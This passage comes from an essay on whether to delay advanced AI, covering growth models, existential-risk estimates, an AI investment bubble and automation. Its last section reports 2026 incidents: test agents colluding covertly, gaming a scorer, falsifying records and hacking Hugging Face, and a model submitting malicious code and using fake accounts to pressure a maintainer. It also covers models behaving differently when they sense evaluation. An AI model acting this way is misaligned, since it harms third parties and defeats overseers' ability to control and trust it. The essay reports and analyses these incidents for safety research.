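This doesn't refute Jones, because a country with few children can use ideas from everywhere else, and the world's population grew throughout those seventy years. Jones himself says that the relevant population is the total for all countries that produce ideas. Comparing countries can't show what happens when their populations all shrink together.

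The Second World War offers a partial test. Military deaths fell mostly on the young, while civilian deaths shrank populations without much changing their age. Acemoglu and colleagues found that military deaths predicted higher output per worker later on and that total war deaths predicted lower output. A shortage of young workers seems to spur invention, but a smaller population alone does not. That is good news for the next few decades, when societies will age faster than they shrink, but we can infer little from it about the year 2300.

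### What stopping AI would do to progress

Peter Thiel, the investor, has complained for years that technology outside computing has barely advanced since about 1970. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he accepted that AI has dangers but said people should go ahead with it because the alternative is total stagnation. This is his judgment rather than the result of a model, and it depends on AI being close to the only remaining source of progress.

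Barnett, whose case for the living came up earlier, gives a reason it might become so. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more. Nearly all innovation would then come from AI, so stopping AI would stop nearly all innovation, even though people who want a pause often say they favour technology in general and are making one exception. Barnett compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would in effect have paused most later technologies too.

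The comparison is good, but the timing of the pause matters. Growth would collapse if governments halted AI after it had come to drive most growth, but if they halted it earlier, the world would keep the growth it already had and forgo the acceleration. That is still a large loss, perhaps an enormous one, though a pause of a few years would mean getting rich later. One of Barnett's critics thinks growth would pass 5% a year even if AI were frozen at its 2027 level, because firms would put existing models into robots. Barnett doubts it, partly because pause proposals usually limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need.

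Present AI already does some of the work of discovery. When Ord was writing *The Precipice*, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) reports that DeepMind has since used AlphaFold to predict and publish 200 million. AI probably also drove much of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. In Jones's first model, if the population falls by 1% a year, each person has to become 1% better at finding ideas each year for growth to hold steady. After a century, people would need to be 2.7 times as good at finding ideas, which existing kinds of AI might well make possible in many fields. After five centuries, they would need to be about 150 times as good, and it is hard to see how growth could hold steady for that long without capable AI or a reversal of the fall in fertility. Jones names AI as one of the things that could keep growth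 going while the population declines.

### A few years' delay against giving up

Jones's second model can also show how quickly a shrinking population starts to hold back income. The table compares income in a world with a steady population and in one whose population begins shrinking by 1% a year today. In both, growth starts at 1%, ideas get harder to find, and AI provides no help.

| Years from now | Income, steady population | Income, shrinking population | Shortfall |
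|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 times today's | 1.09 times | 0.4% |
| 50 | 1.36 times | 1.30 times | 4% |
| 100 | 1.59 times | 1.43 times | 10% |
| 500 | 2.52 times | 1.58 times | 37% |

After ten years the difference is too small to notice and the real decline hasn't begun, so population decline is hardly a reason to oppose a short delay. It is a serious reason to oppose giving up capable AI for good, because people would then need another way to keep making discoveries, or a recovery in birth rates that nobody knows how to produce.

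Capable AI wouldn't solve every problem caused by a shrinking population. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that AI and robots could help pay for pensions, but that nothing replaces the village pub when it closes for lack of customers. If Thailand's fertility rate stayed at 0.8 children per woman for two hundred years, he said, its population would fall from 63 million to about 2 million, and most of its hospitals and schools would have to close however productive the remaining people were.

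In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that stagnation could leave civilisation stuck at a dangerous level of technology, able to make terrible weapons but not yet able to defend against them. Even a small yearly risk of catastrophe becomes a large one if people stay there for a thousand years. How worrying this is depends on the size of the yearly risk. Economists have formally modelled the related idea that faster growth could shorten the dangerous period.

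### The yearly risk from everything except AI

Natural hazards contribute very little to the risk of human extinction. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that if the yearly chance of natural extinction were above 1 in 87,000, our species would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving that long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been under one in a million. The true rate is probably lower than both of these figures.

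The same method is almost useless for dangers that people create, because the record is so short. Humanity has survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons. By the 10% standard, this rules out only a yearly extinction risk above 2.8%, and nobody believes the risk is that high. Estimates of these dangers therefore rest mostly on judgment, and most writers use Ord's. The table converts his estimates for the next hundred years into yearly rates, assuming each risk is spread evenly over the period.

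| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in a century | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards other than disease | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 |
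| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All of these | about 1 in 11 | about 1 in 1,100 |

Adding the 1 in 10 for unaligned AI brings Ord's total to about 1 in 6, the figure he discussed with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers not to take the numbers as objective or precise. He intends them to give the right order of magnitude. Engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows make up about 96% of the non-AI risk, and the catch-alls alone make up more than half.

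Ord reassessed the main risks in a talk in February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions scenario no longer looked likely and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. He thought the nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in February 2026, and the largest donor to work on nuclear peace had pulled out. His view of pandemics was mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and laboratories kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

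Ord gave no new numbers, and said that the old ones had not changed much. Even if the risk of nuclear war tripled, the total yearly risk would rise by only about 2%.

### When delaying AI raises total risk

By McAleese's rule, delay reduces total risk as long as an extra year of safety work lowers the risk from AI more than an extra year without a well-behaved superintelligence raises all other risks combined.

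McAleese guesses that safety work lowers the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point a year. This assumes that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about fifty years to solve the problem. Nature, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than safety work removes. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese says, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

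New technologies pose far larger risks, about 8% over the century for engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories. McAleese considers the argument that these risks are a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. If superintelligence comes first, it can help humanity survive the other transitions, but if it comes last, humanity must get through them unaided and then face AI as well. However, hurrying leaves less time to make the AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would change the order of arrival without bringing AI sooner.

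Spread evenly, all the non-AI risk in the table comes to 0.09% a year. That is still eleven times smaller than McAleese's one percentage point, so by the rule delay wins at first. It won't win for ever, because safety work should bring smaller gains as the remaining risk shrinks. Bostrom's stopping rule fits this case too, with the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, $h$, in place of the death rate. If a successful launch ended every other risk, the best moment to launch would come when the AI risk had fallen to

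$$p^*=\frac{h}{h+r}.$$

If safety improves by 10% a year, the threshold $p^*$ is about 0.9%. A planner who starts from a 10% risk should then wait 23 years, and one who starts from 20% should wait 30. In Bostrom's basic model, where the aim was to lengthen the lives of people now alive, the threshold was 18.6%. So someone who accepts Ord's numbers and cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe has much less reason to hurry than someone who cares about ordinary deaths.

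Much slower safety work or a much more dangerous world could change that. If safety improves by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to about 8%, and the wait from a starting risk of 10% drops to 18 years. If the non-AI risk were ten times Ord's figure, which would mean a 60% chance of catastrophe this century, a planner with safety improving by 10% a year should wait only about two years from a starting risk of 10% and nine years from 20%.

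Spreading the risk evenly across years may also mislead. Suppose that a new method of making pathogens will become cheap in 2035, and that most of the 1-in-30 risk will fall within a year or two of that. Delaying superintelligence from 2034 to 2037 would then add as much as 3.3 percentage points of risk, which is more than McAleese guesses three years of safety work would remove. Nobody knows of such a date, but if one were known, it would be a real argument for developing superintelligence before then.

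### AI may add to the other dangers

McAleese treats AI as a cure for the other risks, but only a superintelligence that does what people want would be one. Weaker systems will come first, and they could make those risks worse. Ord points out that very few people want to release a catastrophic disease. But every tool that lets less skilled people engineer one increases the number who could, and so the chance that one of them would. He expects language models to speed this up unless developers remove their ability to help with such work. Rapid progress in biology also leaves less time to foresee new dangers and prepare for them.

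AI development may itself cause part of the 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, so crediting AI with removing all of that risk would be double counting. A country that races to build superintelligence to escape bioweapons first goes through a period when its own models make bioweapons easier to build.

However, a halt wouldn't avoid that period. If governments stopped development now, today's models would remain in use and would still give attackers whatever help they give now, while nobody would be building the stronger systems that might defend against attacks. This is MacAskill's worry about getting stuck, and it is a stronger argument against a permanent halt than any of Ord's figures for asteroids or nuclear war.

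The strength of this case depends on whether people can build the defences without capable AI. For pandemics, Ord thinks several are within reach. Laboratories can already sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which would reveal a new pathogen as it spread, perhaps before anyone had symptoms. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean the air in schools and offices, as filters already do on aeroplanes. These measures work against both natural and engineered diseases, require little from the public and don't help attackers. Anyone who wants a long delay in AI development has a strong reason to fund them.

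## The case that AI falling short of expectations is a hazard

Some harms can arise even when AI is plentiful and widely used. In a capability shortfall, AI is weaker than people had bet it would be. By late 2026, lenders and investors had bet trillions of dollars on AI.

### From data-centre loans to losses

Suppose a hyperscaler, a large technology firm that runs huge data centres, wants to build another. It can issue bonds, or have a separate company borrow the money, build the data centre and lease it to the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler expects to cover the lease by renting computing power to an AI developer, and the developer expects to pay that rent from sales to its own customers. So the lenders depend on the developer making sales that mostly haven't happened yet.

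The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total over $4 trillion. The US Federal Reserve examined seven companies and found $3 trillion of AI commitments not recorded as debt on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

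In a "circular" deal, a supplier finances its own customer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chipmaker gets $10 billion of sales and probably a higher share price. If the developer then fails to attract customers, the chipmaker's stake loses its value just as its orders disappear. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors and lenders put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

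The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. (The figure comes from 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.) If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a return of 8%, then after six years of spending at that rate, the equipment must earn about $1.9 trillion a year after running costs, or nearly 5% of GDP. Investors would therefore lose a great deal of money even if the AI industry earned $1 trillion a year, which would make it one of the most successful industries in history.

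A crash could therefore happen while AI is still improving. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) pointed out that competition could push down AI companies' profits and set off an abrupt market correction, even if the hoped-for productivity gains arrive. Customers would benefit in that case, but lenders would lose money.

### What a bust would cost

In October 2026 the IMF set out three scenarios for AI. In the best one, AI raises productivity and growth is strong without much inflation. In the second, AI works as promised but chipmakers and builders can't keep up, so prices and interest rates rise before the gains arrive. In the worst, AI falls short of expectations, or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. Investment then falls in the United States, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The IMF says this is not a forecast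 and doesn't say which scenario is most likely.

Press accounts disagree about how much the worst case would cost. 凤凰网 reports that it would take up to 1.3 percentage points off world growth in 2028. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) puts world output in 2028 at 1.1% below expectations. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限*, gives reductions of up to 0.4 points in output, 1.3 in investment and 0.6 in consumption. The 1.3 figure refers to growth in 凤凰网 but to investment in 葛, so one of them may have misreported it. In a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, these estimates imply about $0.5 trillion to $1.5 trillion in lost output.

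That would be a bad year, but 2020 was worse, when world output fell by about 3%. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027. If 2028 would otherwise be similar, the world economy would keep growing even on the highest of these figures.

The damage would be uneven, though. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year before, largely because of AI, so the country could lose a lot if AI fell short of expectations. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April.

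Governments are also less able than usual to respond. Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF said that there is little money for fiscal rescues, and that central banks will stay focused on inflation unless a bust pushes prices down. The Bank of England warns that investors who lose heavily on shares might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs just when governments needed to borrow.

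Some evidence is reassuring. When companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, the Bank of England found little spillover into other markets. Prices partly recovered soon afterwards, so this was a mild test. The biggest hyperscalers also entered the boom with plenty of cash.

The dot-com crash is probably the closest precedent. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002 and took about fifteen years to regain its peak, but the American recession of 2001 was mild, and the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt companies had laid carried internet traffic for years. Less would survive an AI bust, because chips go out of date much faster than cable, though the buildings and power connections would remain.

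### Budgets that count on AI

A government can make the same mistake as a lender by promising pensions or tax cuts based on growth that AI hasn't yet produced. *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the IMF's estimate that wider AI adoption could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, which is a very broad range.

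A finance ministry could plan on the top of that range and get the bottom. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the ministry would expect 2.8% and get 2.1%, and after ten years GDP would be 6.6% smaller than planned. Assuming that taxes take 40% of GDP, spending goes ahead as planned, and the interest rate equals the planned growth rate, the missing tax revenue would add up to nearly 15% of a year's GDP. Debt that would have stayed at 100% of GDP under the plan would reach about 123% of GDP.

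The ministry could avoid most of this by revising its plans every year, as finance ministries generally do. The mistake becomes expensive when the promises are hard to take back, as pension promises are.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worry about machines that are just good enough to replace people, which they call so-so technologies. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) they distinguish two effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over work that people did. The productivity effect is the extra demand when costs fall and people spend the savings on other things. A machine that costs nearly as much as the workers it replaces displaces as many of them as a cheaper one would, but leaves hardly any savings to spend.

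A hypothetical insurer pays 1,000 claims clerks $40,000 a year each. It buys software that does the work of 600 of them, whose wages total $24 million.

| Yearly cost of the software | Clerks replaced | Yearly saving | Jobs the saving could pay for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million | 600 | $2 million | 50 |
| $4 million | 600 | $20 million | 500 |

(The last column assumes that all of the saving goes on wages of $40,000, and it ignores the people who build and run the software.)

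The insurer has a reason to buy the software in both cases. In the first, 600 people lose their jobs for a gain of $2 million, and if the software also makes mistakes that customers spend hours correcting, society as a whole may be poorer.

A firm might knowingly accept the first deal because it expects next year's version to be much better. If AI then stalls, the firm has already lost its clerks and never gets the better version. But the two rows differ only in price, and computing can get cheaper even when models stop improving. For a task that the software already does well, falling prices could turn the first row into the second within a few years, even during a stall. Lower prices would help much less where the problem is errors.

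Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48% a year, while new kinds of work added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new work added back only 0.35%. Automation can therefore remove more demand for labour than new work restores, but these figures are for earlier machines, so they are little evidence of whether AI will do the same.

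In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. This is consistent with so-so automation, although the study can't show how much employers gained.

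Two other studies point the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours. Users reported saving only about 3% of their time. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. The agents resolved roughly 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among novices. This respectable productivity gain did not depend on displacing workers, even though customer support is a popular example of so-so automation.

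All three studies describe models much weaker than those of late 2026. They are a poor guide to where AI is going, but a fair guide to how a stall at a low level would have played out, which for most workers would have been undramatic. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will affect around 40% of the world's jobs, but Kurtenbach quotes her as including jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates. The debate about so-so automation is over how many jobs fall into each group.

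The harm to those who do lose their jobs can last a long time. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8%. So-so automation during a financial bust would therefore cost each displaced worker roughly twice as much in lost earnings as it would when unemployment is low.

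### Stopping at a dangerous level

MacAskill feared that civilisation might get stuck with terrible weapons and no defence against them. The same could happen with AI. If progress stopped when AI could help people break into computers but couldn't yet make those computers secure, attackers would keep their tools indefinitely and the expected defences would never arrive.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe give a reason to take this seriously in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argue that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain the advantage at first and defenders later. A toy version shows how. A program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good tools, which find any given flaw with probability $q$. Defenders fix a fraction $f$ of the flaws they find. An attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that is still open, which happens with probability

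$$1-\left[1-q(1-fq)\right]^{10}.$$

| Chance that the tools find a given flaw | Attacker gets in, if defenders fix everything they find | If they fix 70% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 95% | 39% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 97% |

In the middle column, mediocre tools are the least safe. Poor tools give attackers little to use, while excellent tools let defenders close nearly every hole before attackers can exploit it. Stopping at 50% would be much less safe than never starting or continuing to 99%.

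The last column gives the counter-argument. If hospitals and water companies take months to install fixes, or never install them, then better tools help attackers and do almost nothing for defenders. Stopping at 50% is then no worse than going on. The case for pressing ahead depends on how quickly people fix the flaws they find. AI can help write a fix, but somebody still has to install it on an old machine that can't be switched off.

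The toy model also assumes that the two sides miss different flaws. If everyone used the same tools and missed the same flaws, defenders could find whatever attackers found, and a stall would give them time to fix it all. Continued progress keeps exposing flaws in systems that seemed secure the year before. But while AI is improving, developers can give defenders a new model some months before everyone else gets anything similar. Once the best models stop improving, the freely downloadable ones catch up and that head start disappears. The Bank of England already worries that such open-weight models are cheap to run and that users can easily remove their safeguards, Dow Jones reports.

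The argument for pressing ahead is weaker for biology. The pandemic defences Ord recommends, such as cleaner air and waste water testing, depend far more on money and construction than on better AI. Further progress might speed up vaccine development, but it could also enable more people to do dangerous work, and nobody can vaccinate eight billion people overnight. If AI stalled at an intermediate level, governments could still build most of these defences, and attackers' tools would have stopped improving.

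So an intermediate level of AI capability is a real danger for computer security where defenders repair flaws quickly, but elsewhere it is a weak reason to hurry AI development.

### How likely is an unchosen shortfall?

The security argument holds only if AI progress actually stalls, and recent measurements don't suggest that it is stalling. METR's time horizons were doubling every few months in late 2026. Anyone who predicted a stall in the previous two years would have been wrong, though one could still come without warning.

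The financial argument requires much less to be true, because AI can improve quickly and still disappoint people who expected it to improve faster or be useful sooner. Naam's comparison between benchmarks and real work, and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks, give some idea of how far AI could fall short. Rapid progress makes disappointment more likely in one respect, because every impressive result encourages people to lend more. Georgieva thinks people expect too much of AI in the short term and too little in the long term, and may withdraw their money when productivity doesn't rise at once. On this evidence, a sharp fall in AI investment in the next few years seems quite likely, even if AI keeps improving.

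The most likely kind of shortfall is therefore also the easiest to recover from. Economies recover from financial crises, usually within a decade, though some people who lose their jobs never fully recover. A disaster caused by attackers with intermediate tools could be permanent, but it would require both a stall and a failure to build defences in the meantime.

None of this is much of a reason to develop AI faster. Ministries can reduce the danger by continuing to train radiologists, and banks can do so by lending less against data centres. These steps cost little and don't require any change in the technology. But the borrowing makes a deliberate slowdown more expensive, because lenders lose money if a government restricts AI, just as they do if the technology disappoints. Fear of new controls on AI and data centres added to a worldwide sell-off of technology shares when the Democrats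 won the American midterm elections in November 2026, according to posttoday. As borrowing against future AI grows, more people will have a financial reason to oppose a pause, even one that safety testing showed to be necessary.

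## The case that advanced AI is the greater danger

All the benefits described so far depend on capable AI doing roughly what people want. Many AI researchers think that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and that a failure in a sufficiently powerful system could kill everyone. Many of them would be glad to have the technology later but object to building it before anyone can control it.

### How developers could lose control

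Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book calls for a global ban, begin with how developers train modern AI systems. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its tasks, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can then read the system's aims from the numbers, and many different aims could produce the same good performance in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception.

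*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a simpler way for an AI's aims to go wrong. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something measurable instead. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. It found a spot where it could score by hitting the same three targets over and over, and it kept doing this while its boat crashed into others and caught fire.

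A system with odd aims might also seek power, because money, computers and continued operation help with almost any aim. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Their argument has three premises, which they call plausible but not certain. The first is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. The second is that imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and that companies will still want to use them. The third is that some of these agents will deliberately seek power over people.

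In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that written rules may not prevent this. Developers give a system a goal and some restrictions in ordinary language. If the system can't easily reach the goal within the restrictions, he writes, it will tend to find a reading of them that lets it succeed, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes in tax law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but developers may get few chances to do the same with a system that is smarter than the best lawyers.

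Engineers usually learn to make things safe by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because developers can only practise on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Tests may not help much either if a system behaves well only while watched. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

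People might also have little time to react. Bengio points out that once a single AI matches the best AI researchers, its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies. He thinks getting from there to superintelligence could take only months.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Bengio claims only that nobody can show it would be safe, and that with so much at stake people should want very strong evidence before they dismiss the danger. His claim is much easier to defend than theirs. Training may work better than the theory suggests, and the analogy with evolution is loose, since evolution had no engineers checking its results along the way. But Bengio's claim is enough to justify a good deal of caution, even if disaster isn't certain.

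### Can people make up for a delay later?

People who hold this view argue that delay mostly postpones AI's benefits, while extinction would rule them out forever. A cure for cancer that arrives in 2040 instead of 2035 still works from 2040 onwards. Hendrycks and colleagues answer the most ambitious accelerationists on their own terms. If each year of delay puts one more galaxy out of humanity's reach, extinction could put billions out of reach. By this reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a billion.

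Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developed slowly and carefully until the existential risk is negligible, which they suggest means less than 0.001% per century. That is a tenth of Ord's estimate for natural hazards such as asteroids, and a ten-thousandth of his estimate for unaligned AI. If safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, getting from Ord's 1 in 10 to 0.001% would take 87 years. Over that time, by Ord's figures, the other dangers would add up to a 7.6% chance of existential catastrophe.

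The stopping rule that gave a threshold of about 0.9% for a planner who cares only about existential risk justifies waiting for 0.001% only if all other existential risks total about one in a million a year. That would be right if asteroids and volcanoes were the only other dangers, but a 0.001% threshold is too strict for a world with engineered diseases, unless safety work goes very fast. (If safety work cut the risk from AI by 90% a year, the 87-year wait would shrink to four years.) The 0.001% figure is only an example, though, and the advice to go slowly doesn't depend on it.

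The reply is also weaker for people who die while the world waits, because they never get the benefits. Bengio imagines AI quickly doubling life expectancy and says the bet isn't worth much if it risks everyone dying or losing their freedom. In Bostrom's basic model, the best plan is to wait about seven years, until the risk is just under 10%, if success would give people 80 more years instead of 40, the risk starts at 20% and safety improves by 10% a year. So even someone who counts only the life-years of people now alive should slow down in Bengio's example, but they would still launch at a risk that Bengio would find appalling. To justify waiting longer, people have to care about something else too, such as their freedom, the survival of humanity or the generations that might follow.

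### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

For years the evidence for this argument came mostly from games and small experiments, but two incidents in July 2026 involved real targets and some of the world's most capable models.

In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than a million entries from a message board the agents had set up for themselves.

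OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program through one particular flaw, but for an estimated 30–40% of the programs this was impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents ended up using it as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting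 the answers they already had.

Bengio described something close to this in his essay about two years earlier. The agents couldn't reach their goal within the rules, and they looked for a way around them. The incident also resembles Russell's coffee example, because the agents collected stolen passwords, administrator rights and access to another company's servers in pursuit of a passing grade. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in anyway.

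Contrary to what the coffee example predicts, some agents gathered information for the rest by deliberately ruining their own chances of passing. This may mean little, since the agents that recruited these volunteers often picked ones with hardly any budget left, which had little to lose.

The transcripts show no sign of a plan to gain power over people. Many agents wanted to falsify their own records to trick the scorer, but according to Greenblatt (2026), agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A system that threatened humanity would also have to be far harder to stop than these agents were. Most of them stopped running on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

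But OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, and it failed to do so for more than a thousand of them. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

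### The British test and its replay

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Nobody came to harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

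In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a fictional character in the test. If this was only a mistake, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Just before it submitted the code, the model had to rely on a summary of its work. They added facts to this summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

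After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. When it carried on working, it attacked in every trial, even with 16 additions, so evidence that a real person would suffer made no measurable difference. The researchers then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack. This mostly worked, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

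Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. OpenAI made the GPT models in the table, and Anthropic made the others.

| Model | Trials in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its written reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
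| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Anthropic's newer models do much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers can't tell whether that recognition explains the improvement. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its trials it wrote that the results it was getting were fake, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

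The replay is good evidence for the first step of the argument. It shows that a model can give the right answer about an action and then take the action anyway, so developers can't rely on asking a model about its values. Monitoring may be less reliable too, because Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real, and a monitor could easily take such reasoning for an innocent mistake. But Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity tasks, and they think the model was most likely just trying to finish its assignment. That is very different from trying to take over the world, and neither incident shows how likely a misbehaving superintelligence would be to kill everyone.

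### How likely is a catastrophe?

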